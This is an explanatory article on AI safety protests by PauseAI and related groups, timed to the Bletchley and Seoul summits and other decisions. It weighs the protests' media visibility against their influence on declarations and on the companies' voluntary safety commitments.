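# AI safety protests timed to international summits and legislative votes

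## Who organises these protests, and why they choose the date of a decision

AI safety protests are demonstrations by people who want governments or companies to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems, mainly because they fear that such systems could escape human control. Small groups have held them since the spring of 2023. Many are timed protests, held on or shortly before a date tied to a public decision, such as the opening of an international summit, a vote in a legislature or a governor's deadline for signing a bill. In an office protest, demonstrators gather at an AI company's premises and address the company.

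A protest outside a company's offices can still be timed to a summit or vote. On 14 November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. They called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet five days later, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. It is an open question whether timing a protest this way makes it more noticeable or more likely to change a decision.

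### The organisers

PauseAI, a mostly volunteer international group, has organised most of the protests around AI summits. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. But an early PauseAI protest list dates the Brussels protest to 23 May, after protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

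PauseAI wants to pause the training of AI systems more capable than today's until developers can show they are safe, ideally under an international treaty. The pause would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. In *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Joseph Miller (2026), who runs the British chapter, describes an international agency that would decide when developers may build more powerful systems and would let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the deployment of superhuman AI.

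PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026, with a presence in more than fifteen countries. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in early June 2026 Miller reported that the international body could fund it only through the end of that month. A year before Miller wrote, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people; in February 2026 about 300 marched through King's Cross in London. He estimates that attendance doubles about every seven months, but calls the fit very rough. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that another London march in November 2026 drew "hundreds", which is too imprecise to test his estimate.

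PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, though the shared name causes confusion. PauseAI lists it as a California nonprofit corporation registered on 24 January 2024. Its founder and executive director is Holly Elmore; *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) shows her at a demonstration on Capitol Hill. The chapters in Britain, France and Germany belong to a federation that the international body coordinates, while the American group works with them only informally. By early September 2026 relations had worsened, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, announced by email that PauseAI no longer endorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US. The dispute was about how activists should treat people who work on AI. The email condemned attacks on character. In the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* on the forum LessWrong, several readers replied that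 harmful work does reflect on the character of those who do it. A protest by one group, such as a PauseAI US demonstration in Washington, is therefore weak evidence of the other's strategy.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which favours civil disobedience, in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested three Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, the two founders split from it because its leaders had refused to let them take illegal direct action. Pull the Plug, a British campaign about AI's existing harms, helped organise the February 2026 march. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi created Stop The AI Race, the movement behind the November rally in San Francisco.

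### Why a summit

PauseAI argues that nobody has paused AI development yet because a company or country that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. Each therefore has a reason to continue even if it accepts the danger, and only an agreement that binds the main competitors removes that reason. Between countries, that means a treaty, which negotiators have to meet to work out, so PauseAI is interested in summits. Its *Why we need AI Safety Summits* concludes that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit".

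PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a second route besides a treaty, through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML, so by the group's reasoning a refusal by any of the three would stop the industry. Still, most of the group's public effort has gone into the treaty. Its early aim was to get one government to host a summit, and four have taken place.

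Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 100 invited guests. All 28 attending countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text that acknowledged risks from AI, including the problem of keeping systems aligned with human intent. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, PauseAI called the result an important first step but "far from enough", because the group wanted a binding treaty.

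South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its scope was unclear for months, and early on it was described as a "virtual mini summit". Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to test their systems and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Twenty-seven countries signed a new statement. Unlike the Bletchley text, the company commitments gave campaigners specific promises from named firms that outsiders could later check.

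At Bletchley, France agreed to host the next large meeting, planned for November 2024. It later postponed the meeting to February 2025 and changed the title from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". PauseAI reported that safety would be one of five tracks, and complained that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed "alarmist discourse" and compared worries about AI to those about the Y2K computer bug. Before the summit opened, PauseAI thought it increasingly unlikely that the meeting would produce the regulation the group wanted.

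India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. It scheduled its own demonstration outside the European Parliament in Brussels for 23 February, three days after the summit closed.

### How governments make a declaration, and how legislatures make a law

Officials write most of a summit's declaration before the politicians arrive. The host usually circulates a draft weeks or months in advance. Other governments consult their ministries and send back changes, and the host merges these and negotiates the phrases still in dispute. By the time ministers arrive, few or no phrases remain open. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, which would hardly have been possible if the text were still being negotiated.

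Treaties follow a similar calendar over a longer period. PauseAI's preferred precedents are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on persistent organic pollutants. In both cases, the best-known meeting came near the end of the negotiations. Governments reached the Montreal Protocol after a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and several negotiating rounds. They finished the text of the Stockholm Convention in Johannesburg in December 2000, about five months before ministers met to sign it in Stockholm.

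A protest outside the venue on opening day comes late to influence the wording of a summit's text, but it is still open which governments will sign, what leaders will say in their speeches, what companies will promise alongside the text, and who will host the next meeting. The United States and Britain, for example, refused to sign in Paris. PauseAI held its protest on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit, and asked ministers to attend, which some had not planned to do, and to start treaty negotiations. Ministers could still decide to attend, but eight days is a short time in which to get a new paragraph into a text that dozens of governments have to accept.

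A bill offers more dates, and they differ in how much remains to be decided:

- **Agenda.** Politicians choose whether to take up a subject at all. Campaigners can ask for attention, but there is no text to support or oppose and often no fixed day.
- **Drafting.** Sponsors, officials, committees and lobbyists settle who must do what, and from what size of AI system upwards. Most of the substance takes shape here, in meetings that few reporters attend.
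- **Vote.** Members face a yes or a no, sometimes with amendments. Pressure works on those who have not made up their minds.
- **Signature.** In American states a governor can sign or veto, which gives campaigners one addressee and a legal deadline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024 after both chambers had passed it. The European Union has no equivalent: Parliament and the member governments must agree on the same text.
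- **Enforcement.** Regulators write guidance, set priorities and decide whom to pursue. A law can gain or lose much of its force at this point, usually without an event to gather around.

In both processes, the decisions with a public date tend to come after the stage with the most room for change, which tends to have no public date. A protest timed to get noticed may therefore have less chance of getting results. The governor's decision on whether to sign a bill is an exception, because it is late and public but the outcome is still open.

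### The case for the date, and the case against

The simplest argument for protesting at a summit is that reporters are already there. An editor who has sent someone to Bletchley or Paris can get a protest story with little extra effort, and the protest supplies pictures and a dissenting voice for a meeting held mostly behind closed doors. This is plausible, but in its own guidance PauseAI emphasises novelty, which would help on any date. It tells would-be organisers that even small protests can get good coverage because the subject is new, and that a protest with a single participant can have a big impact. PauseAI's early media list also shows that a protest could reach large outlets without a summit. The articles it ties to a particular protest all concern company premises: Politico and Euronews on Microsoft's Brussels office in 2023, and Bloomberg, VentureBeat and ReadWrite on OpenAI in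 February 2024. However, the list is the group's own and stops early in 2024, so it cannot settle how much a summit date helps.

A decision also lets protesters address their demand to a specific person. Unlike "Pause AI", the demand "Minister, go to Seoul and open treaty talks" specifies who should do what, and by when, and a journalist can ask the minister for an answer. The November 2026 rallies had the same advantage, since two presidents with power over the two leading AI industries were about to meet.

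A summit also helps small groups coordinate, because it gives them a shared date that volunteers in both Nairobi and Berlin can explain to passers-by. A group with a few dozen active members in each city looks small in any one of them, but it can present same-day protests in thirteen countries as a single event, as PauseAI did before the Seoul summit. Stop The AI Race used the Trump–Xi meeting in this way and gathered people in about twenty cities, with roughly 100 in Paris by the organisers' count.

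PauseAI's leaders justify protest mainly by its effect on lawmakers' incentives. They say a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed with their position but could not act without public support. On this view, a politician whom experts have convinced may still do nothing if she has heard about the issue from the industry but not from her voters. A protest would show her that some voters care. This reasoning supports sustained, visible turnout in her constituency, but less clearly a one-day protest outside a summit in another country. Emails and meetings, which PauseAI also uses, may show voters' concern just as well.

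One objection to this timing is that the text is mostly settled by then, as the calendar above shows. Another is that protesters must compete for attention with the summit's own news, and larger summits produce more of it. According to Uno TV's *Manifestantes piden a EE. UU. y China un tratado*, the meeting that the November 2026 marchers chose also had nuclear arms reduction and war in the Middle East on its agenda, and analysts thought concrete agreements were unlikely and one on AI even less likely. Coverage of such a meeting can easily leave out 150 people marching in San Francisco.

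Dependence on the host may be the more serious weakness. The host picks a summit's name, date, guests and topics. France moved the third summit by three months and gave less priority to the subject PauseAI cared about, and the group could only turn up on the new date and object. In September 2024 the American and British governments surprised PauseAI by announcing two smaller safety meetings in San Francisco for that November, which left campaigners about two months to respond.

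Organisers can also schedule a protest around their own events. Miller reports that people sign up much more readily for a conference with well-known speakers than for a protest, so the British chapter holds the two close together and invites conference attendees to the protest. If the aim is turnout, a protest group's own conference may be a better event to schedule around than a government's summit. Organisers also have aims unrelated to policy. PauseAI lists social bonding among its reasons for protesting, and new members are worth having whatever a summit declaration contains.

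### Visibility and influence

Visibility and influence are separate outcomes of a protest. Visibility is how far people notice the protest, judged by its turnout, the number and reach of the outlets that report it, and whether they report its demand. Coverage may leave out the demand, for example when a photograph of placards appears above an article about something else. Influence is a change in what a decision-maker says or does that would not have happened without the protest. A highly visible protest can have no influence, and people can also influence decision-makers out of public view, such as in a quiet meeting with a committee clerk.

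Influence is much harder to show, because it depends on what would have happened without the protests. PauseAI's first goal was to persuade a government to hold a summit, and the group writes that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". The timing suggests a causal link but does not prove one, and even the five-week interval is doubtful. Britain announced the summit on 7 June 2023, less than three weeks after the earliest protest on the group's own list. Five weeks fits better if the count starts on 5 May, when PauseAI announced that protest.

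More importantly, the timeline in the group's own FAQ lists other events from those weeks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to warn about extinction. OpenAI published a post on governing superintelligence. On 30 May, staff of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a public statement acknowledging the risk. Any of these events, or plans that predated them all, could have influenced the British government. The protests may have contributed, but the order of events cannot show that they did. Better evidence would be an official's account that mentions the protest, a draft that moved closer to the protesters' demand afterwards, or a similar government that faced no protest and behaved differently.

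A fair comparison of protests needs the same facts about each: its date and place, the turnout and who counted it, the demand, the outlets that reported it, the official response, and what the decision-makers did. For the London march of February 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things, but a writer who compared the 500 with another protest's peak could report growth that never happened.

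## Bletchley Park, October and November 2023

PauseAI protested twice around the first AI summit. On 21 October 2023, eleven days before the summit opened, its supporters demonstrated in several countries. On 1 November, the opening day, a smaller group stood outside Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre near London where the British government hosted the summit.

### The international protest of 21 October

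Organisers announced the October protest for seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. PauseAI (2023) counted eight countries in its press release, which left out Boston and added Jerusalem and Berlin. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group that also wanted a pause, wrote afterwards that the protests had gone ahead but did not list the cities or give attendance, so both counts are of planned protests.

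The only turnout figure is for San Francisco, where an attendee commented under *TOMORROW*, the LessWrong post that had advertised the day's protests, that 30 to 40 people had come. The attendee already knew roughly 80% of them from local AI safety circles, and doubted that the campaign had yet started a protest movement outside those circles. If all seven cities had matched San Francisco, the total would have been 210 to 280, but it was probably lower, since few other cities have so many people who work on AI safety.

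The same attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest as they walked or drove past during the two hours. Perhaps a quarter of the groups on foot took a flyer. The San Francisco organiser put the cost at about $2,000, not counting her own salary, and called the event a success at that price. The attendee replied that including the participants' time raised the true cost above $10,000.

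The organiser expected most people to see the protest later, through pictures, videos and press reports. Most coverage of a September protest outside Meta's San Francisco office had appeared over the following two weeks. A similar delay in October would have put the coverage in the week of the summit, when editors wanted stories about AI but had many to choose from.

Some readers of the post thought protest was a mistake altogether. One argued that it reduces a position to a slogan, makes that position hard to abandon later, and does not raise awareness, because policymakers already know about the problem. Another reader answered that almost nobody outside technology circles had heard of extinction risk except in fiction, and that people will not believe a danger is close if they never see anyone angry about it. The San Francisco protest provides little evidence for or against either view,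 because nobody asked passers-by afterwards what they thought.

The day before, the London local paper Westminster Extra ran a preview, *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023). Foot reported the demand correctly and let Alistair Stewart, a founder of the British group, explain his fears about disinformation, surveillance and human extinction. But Foot placed the summit at a secret location in the capital, although PauseAI's own announcement named Bletchley Park. The government provided a statement about its AI Standards Hub, which had nothing to do with a pause. Stewart thought ministers were taking AI seriously compared with other governments, but he saw the protesters' job as telling them that they were not doing enough.

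PauseAI addressed three audiences and made the same requests on both days. It asked policymakers to stop companies from building superintelligence, using regulations and hardware restrictions that apply before training begins, because a dangerous capability is hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. It asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth.

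### At the gate on 1 November

For the summit's first day, PauseAI (2023) called for "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. It gave no attendance figure. In *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (TIME), Perrigo (2023) described "a small coterie" of protesters with banners and placards outside the front gate.

Perrigo wrote that the group wanted a temporary pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. This was milder than the demand on the group's website but did not contradict it, because a pause with no fixed end date can still be temporary. He also quoted a protester, Gideon Futerman, who said that polls increasingly showed public support for slowing AI and that members of the public had offered encouragement all day.

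The protesters had little chance of talking to the delegates. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, a report for the Islington Tribune, Rowley (2023) described high metal fences, road blocks, and dozens of police on foot, bicycles and horses. She could not get near enough "to see the grass", and the protesters she met were outside the same barriers. A delegate might have seen a placard from a car, but protesters would have needed an invitation to argue with a minister. In practice, the protest's audience was reporters and people from the town.

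Rowley also reported the demand. She recorded a placard that read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer" and interviewed Kabir Kumar, who feared his eight-year-old sister would not live to adulthood and doubted the summit would do enough to prevent it. PauseAI lists one media outlet for the day, New Scientist.

A protest by a handful of people in the rain led to a quotation in TIME. The October protest involved many more people across several countries, but the only press coverage that can be tied to it is a preview in a local London paper. Other reports may have appeared and since become hard to find. The difference fits the idea that reporters cover a protest when it is close to where they are already working. It is less clear that the date alone helped, since the October protest also took place in the run-up to the summit.

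### A demand the organisers had already refused

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, prepared the summit as the Prime Minister's representative. PauseAI's press release for 21 October quoted him as saying that "Pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting. He had therefore turned down the main demand before either protest began.

*On the UK Summit*, a long review of the event, records that Clifford had already published the summit's objectives on 10 September. The government wanted a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for organisations, joint work on safety, and a display of what safe AI could do. The objectives did not include a halt to training. Days before the opening, Clifford wrote in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that he hoped the summit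 would help governments build expertise faster. Under this plan, officials would examine new models as companies built them, while PauseAI wanted that development to stop.

The hosts were no more receptive to the request to put safety before growth. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told industry guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. She said that if people became too frightened, the health service and other sectors would not adopt AI.

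By late October, the protesters were asking for something the host had rejected, at a meeting whose purpose it had set weeks earlier, so they had little hope of changing the official text. They could still show reporters that some people thought the official programme was too weak, and the articles by Perrigo and Rowley suggest that they did so on a small scale.

### What the governments signed

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the uses and harms of AI that already exist and then turns to frontier systems. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, agreed to identify safety risks of shared concern, build "risk-based policies" in their own countries, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They affirmed that those who create powerful AI systems are responsible for making them safe. According to Clifford, the declaration was the first text in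 which governments agreed on what frontier AI is, a contentious point when the negotiations started.

A week later he confirmed to MPs that the declaration was not binding, and said the drafters had kept it "relatively high-level" so that both China and the United States could sign (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The governments set no limit on training, did not ban any kind of system, and did not say when a pause might become necessary.

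No sentence in the declaration can be traced to the protests. The passages on risk and international cooperation follow the objectives of 10 September, and the government published the finished text on the morning of the gate protest. The October protests took place eleven days before publication and could have prompted a late edit, but no official has described one, and the text contains none of PauseAI's specific requests.

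The closest parallel to the plea to put safety ahead of growth is in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), which covers the closed discussions. Participants concluded that the promise of benefits "should not be a reason to skip or rush safety testing". But they assumed that companies would keep developing frontier models, and wanted them to do so under secure conditions and with rigorous tests.

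When the committee's chair asked what the summit had accomplished, Clifford said first that AI safety was now on the international agenda. He also cited the declaration, a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an agreement under which nine companies would let governments test their next models before release, and the two further summits. He credited the focus on safety to Rishi Sunak's observation, that summer, that AI systems were surprising their own creators. He did not mention campaigners, but this is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because officials seldom have a reason to credit protesters.

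Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, came somewhat closer to the protesters' position. He told reporters at the summit that he disagreed with calls for a pause but did not rule one out, and that the industry would have to consider the question seriously at some point in the next five years. This was much less than the support in principle that PauseAI had asked companies for. He was also responding to an idea that had circulated since March, when an open letter that eventually gathered more than 33,000 signatures called for a six-month halt. Nothing in Perrigo's report suggests that he had the protesters at the gate in mind.

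### Other campaigns in the same week

Several other groups campaigned for much the same thing as PauseAI. Control AI, which wanted strict limits on the scale of AI systems and an international safety body, ran a larger campaign in London and commissioned a YouGov poll. According to Campaign for AI Safety, 74% of British respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% favoured a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Campaign for AI Safety also put up a few billboards asking for a pause and promoted a petition for a worldwide moratorium, which then had 48 signatures.

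If a minister became more receptive to a ban that autumn, the poll would explain it at least as well as the protests. Futerman himself relied on polling when he spoke to TIME. A national survey is better evidence of what voters think than attendance at a protest, particularly when most of the protesters already know each other.

The protesters at the gate mainly feared that AI could cause human extinction, and that argument also had advocates with better access to delegates. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had made the case powerfully in speeches and interviews before the summit. Martin wrote that fears of catastrophe dominated some of the discussions inside,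 but by no means all of them.

Other campaigners took the opposite position. In the week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023) noted criticism of the event's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" attention to hypothetical risks. Connected by Data, a data governance campaign group, joined the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress to organise an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They wanted communities, civil society and workers to have a voice, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) announced adverts targeting the phones and computers of delegates at Bletchley. The group's director, Clara Maguire, said that AI's risks "aren't frontier, they're here", and the adverts used AI-generated images to accuse Sunak of letting technology companies set the agenda.

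The open letter got far more coverage than the protests. Its organisers' list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including the Financial Times, the Guardian, Associated Press and the BBC's main evening news programmes. The list slightly overstates the coverage, since at least three entries are the same story in different outlets, but the gap is still large. The letter depended on the summit's date as much as the protests did, but it also had established organisations behind it, spokespeople ready for interviews, and an exclusive for one newspaper. Reporters evidently look for critics to quote around a summit, but they may choose whichever ones are easiest to quote.

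There are also better signs that this criticism reached decision-makers. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term harms. At the committee hearing, the MP Dawn Butler brought up the organisations that had felt left out. Emran Mian, a senior official, replied that press reports had "massively oversold" the divide between groups worried about present and future risks, and Clifford pointed out that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of bias in an AI model. This does not prove that the open letter changed the programme, since officials may have planned the broader scope all along. But if outside pressure did alter the declaration, the more likely effect was greater attention to present-day harms, which PauseAI had not come to ask for.

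American policy was another influence. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government when they train potentially dangerous models. On the opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American safety institute in a speech in London. Officials from other governments had these measures to react to while the protesters stood at the gate.

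PauseAI judged the summit an important first step but far from enough, which was close to its view beforehand. In its press releases for both protests, Joep Meindertsma had praised Britain's leadership and complained that the country lacked urgency. The next protest on PauseAI's list after 1 November is the demonstration at OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 February 2024.

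## Seoul, May 2024

PauseAI held its second international protest on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before South Korea and Britain opened the second AI summit. The protest took place in more countries than the one before Bletchley, but reporters described small crowds, with about 20 people in London and about a dozen in San Francisco. The London group stood outside the ministry helping to host the summit. The San Francisco group stood outside OpenAI, which happened to announce a new flagship model, GPT-4o, that morning.

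### Thirteen countries or fourteen cities

Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported in TIME that protests had taken place in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) gave fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. Both figures can be right only if San Francisco and New York were the only American cities with protests and every other country had a protest in just one city. However, a local discussion group had announced a protest for that evening in Portland, Oregon. It may not have gone ahead, or DailyAI may have worked from an incomplete list.

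The figure of thirteen is also somewhat uncertain. PauseAI's list of milestones gives the same number and names the same six countries as Gordon, in the same order, so one of them probably took the count from the other. It is best treated as the organisers' figure.

Turnout in most of the other cities is unknown. If all fourteen cities had matched London, the total would have been 280, but it was almost certainly lower, because London has consistently held larger protests than any other city, according to Miller. Turnout in San Francisco had fallen. An attendee counted 30 to 40 people there in October 2023, and KQED, the city's public broadcaster, found about a dozen in May.

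The day of the week may be part of the reason. The October protest fell on a Saturday, whereas this one took place on a Monday morning, when most supporters were at work. An early draft of the announcement by PauseAI (2024) wrongly called 13 May a Saturday, so the organisers may not have chosen a working day on purpose. One advantage of a weekday is that ministries and company offices are full. Miller attributes differences of this kind to organising, saying that in his experience attendance always follows the amount of work put into it.

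### Reaching ministers before they left

According to its website, as quoted by DailyAI, PauseAI wanted to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would represent their countries at the summit that the risks were too large to ignore and that only they could fix the problem. Protesters who want to change a minister's instructions have to reach her before she leaves, so the protest at the Bletchley gate had come too late.

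The format of the Seoul summit gave PauseAI another reason to protest at home. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an online session for heads of government on 21 May and a meeting of digital ministers in Seoul the next day. Leaders could join the online session from their own offices, so a demonstrator in London was closer to Rishi Sunak, who co-chaired it, than one in Seoul would have been.

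PauseAI asked ministers to attend the summit and begin negotiating a treaty. It also wanted the summit's main goal to be an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. DailyAI pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested something similar.

The request to attend was the easiest of these to grant, and it mattered more in some countries than in others. It was redundant in Britain, where the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was already due to host the ministers' meeting with her South Korean counterpart, according to Inquirer Tech's *AI Seoul Summit to be held in May 2024* (2024). Brazil is a better test, because PauseAI supporters protested in São Paulo and the government opted out of the summit, according to KQED, which relied on Reuters. Brazil had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but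 it is not among the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. The protest therefore did not produce a Brazilian signature, though the test is still weak because São Paulo is not the capital and nobody recorded how many people turned up.

### Outside OpenAI and outside the ministry

PauseAI's guide for organisers, *Organizing a protest*, recommends a place that suits the message, such as a company's headquarters, a parliament or a ministry. The London group followed this advice and chose the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Donelan ran. Protesters there chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". The San Francisco protest was timed to a meeting of governments, but its location and placards were aimed at OpenAI's engineers. One placard read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience."

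The protests almost certainly coincided with the GPT-4o launch by accident. OpenAI announced its livestream only three days ahead, too late for anyone to arrange protests in thirteen countries around it. KQED still began its headline with the launch, "As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech". The article's first sentence tied the protest to Seoul, and much of the rest covered the coming summit and the Bletchley Declaration, with only one paragraph on the new model. The launch seems to have made the protest timely for an editor in San Francisco, and the summit gave the reporter something to explain.

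Gordon's report from London opened with the summit, one week away, and the protesters' demand that governments regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new cutting-edge models. It did not mention GPT-4o. Most of the article explained why people had come. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said that demand for her work had dropped since ChatGPT appeared, but that her main reason was fear of what later systems could do. Anthony Bailey worried that the systems easiest to lose control of would also be the most profitable. Gideon Futerman, whom TIME had quoted at the Bletchley gate six months earlier, gave a speech accusing the companies of stealing other people's work. Gordon also reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could cause human extinction, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks such fears are exaggerated.

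Both articles reported the call for a pause, with small differences. KQED described a halt to systems more powerful than ChatGPT and said that routine AI products could continue. Gordon wrote that the protesters would let development resume if companies agreed to thorough safety testing, which is looser than PauseAI's own condition that developers first show a system to be safe. Only KQED's report from the company's door mentioned the treaty, the demand that depended most on the summit. It quoted Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, as saying that "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" were the only ones with the power to stop the race. Liron Shapira, a spokesperson, hoped regulators would establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority. Neither article mentioned the request that ministers attend.

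London got an article in TIME without a product launch, so the launch was not necessary for coverage. The summit may not have been necessary either, at least at OpenAI. Bloomberg and other outlets covered a protest that PauseAI (2024) called at the same headquarters for 12 February, when no summit was near. That protest had its own news hook, because OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on military use from its policies a month earlier, but it still suggests that a famous company can attract reporters on an ordinary day.

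Location probably mattered too. Gordon worked in TIME's London bureau and KQED covers the Bay Area, so each reported on a local protest. For the London article, the summit mattered mainly because it had given groups on several continents a reason to protest on the same day. Twenty people outside a ministry would probably not have been enough for an article in an American magazine, but TIME's headline was about protesters "around the world". The date may therefore have helped more by making many small protests look like one large one than by putting reporters nearby, as the Bletchley summit had.

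### How far to go, and whom to blame

PauseAI kept the May protests lawful. *PauseAI Protest* (2024), Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality's announcement for the Oregon march, bound participants to the group's code of conduct, which requires them to remain nonviolent and obey the law, and asks for "constructive action over doom". The reason given in the guide for organisers is that most people support peaceful protest, and that a protest does not turn the public against its cause unless it becomes violent.

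Other activists, including the founders of Stop AI, thought this was too timid. The small turnout in May lends some support to their view. A company can continue its livestream while a dozen people hold placards outside, and OpenAI did not answer KQED's request for comment. A blockade is harder to ignore, and arrests attract news coverage.

PauseAI was trying to win over ministers. Its case for protest assumes that politicians will act once they see that ordinary voters are worried, and a minister can more easily dismiss people who break the law as unrepresentative. Steele, who had lost freelance work and was frightened about the future, was probably a more persuasive messenger to ministers than someone under arrest. Disruption makes more sense for a group that wants to raise a company's costs directly, so part of the disagreement about tactics was about whether governments or companies were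 the better target.

The placard telling OpenAI's staff to quit is also in tension with Meindertsma's argument for a treaty. The placard appeals to employees' consciences and implies that they could leave. The treaty argument starts from the claim that competition traps everyone in the industry, in which case one engineer's resignation changes little.

### What Seoul produced

PauseAI had asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth, as it had before Bletchley. The summit moved away from that request. In his opening speech, President Yoon Suk Yeol said Seoul would expand the discussion to "innovation and inclusivity". CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive.

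Governments did more on research and testing. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to form a network of their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. By then Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes, following Britain and the United States. The ministers' statement of 22 May went a little further than Bletchley on risk. Its signatories agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but no government opened talks on a treaty.

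The most concrete result was a set of company pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May with sixteen signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China.

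Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to explain how the company would assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It also had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and describe how the company would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, a company that could not do this promised not to develop or deploy the model. Each company also agreed to assign internal responsibility for these promises and report publicly on how it was carrying them out, though it could withhold sensitive commercial information.

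The promise not to develop a model was a kind of conditional pause, and the closest thing agreed in Seoul to PauseAI's demand. But companies could keep training more capable models until they found a risk they considered intolerable, whereas PauseAI wanted them to stop first and resume only after someone had shown that the next model would be safe. The companies also set their own thresholds and judged whether they had crossed them, and the commitments included no penalties. PauseAI noted that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. Still, the new ones were specific enough that in 2025 the group could accuse Google DeepMind of breaking them.

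### Whether the protests could have changed the commitments

The announcement came eight days after the protests. It is unclear when the talks with the companies began, but the main ideas predated the protests. Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and said it would pause training if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI released a comparable framework that December. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had recommended the approach in a paper, under the name "responsible capability scaling", and had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind's framework came out on 17 May 2024, four days after the protests, which is too little time for a company to write such a document.

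This leaves little for the protests to have caused. They could in principle have persuaded a hesitant company to sign, or led to stronger wording at the last moment. OpenAI, the only company known to have had protesters at its door that day, had the least to change because it already had a framework. Sixteen companies with their own lawyers, in countries from Canada to China, would also have had trouble agreeing to a substantial late change.

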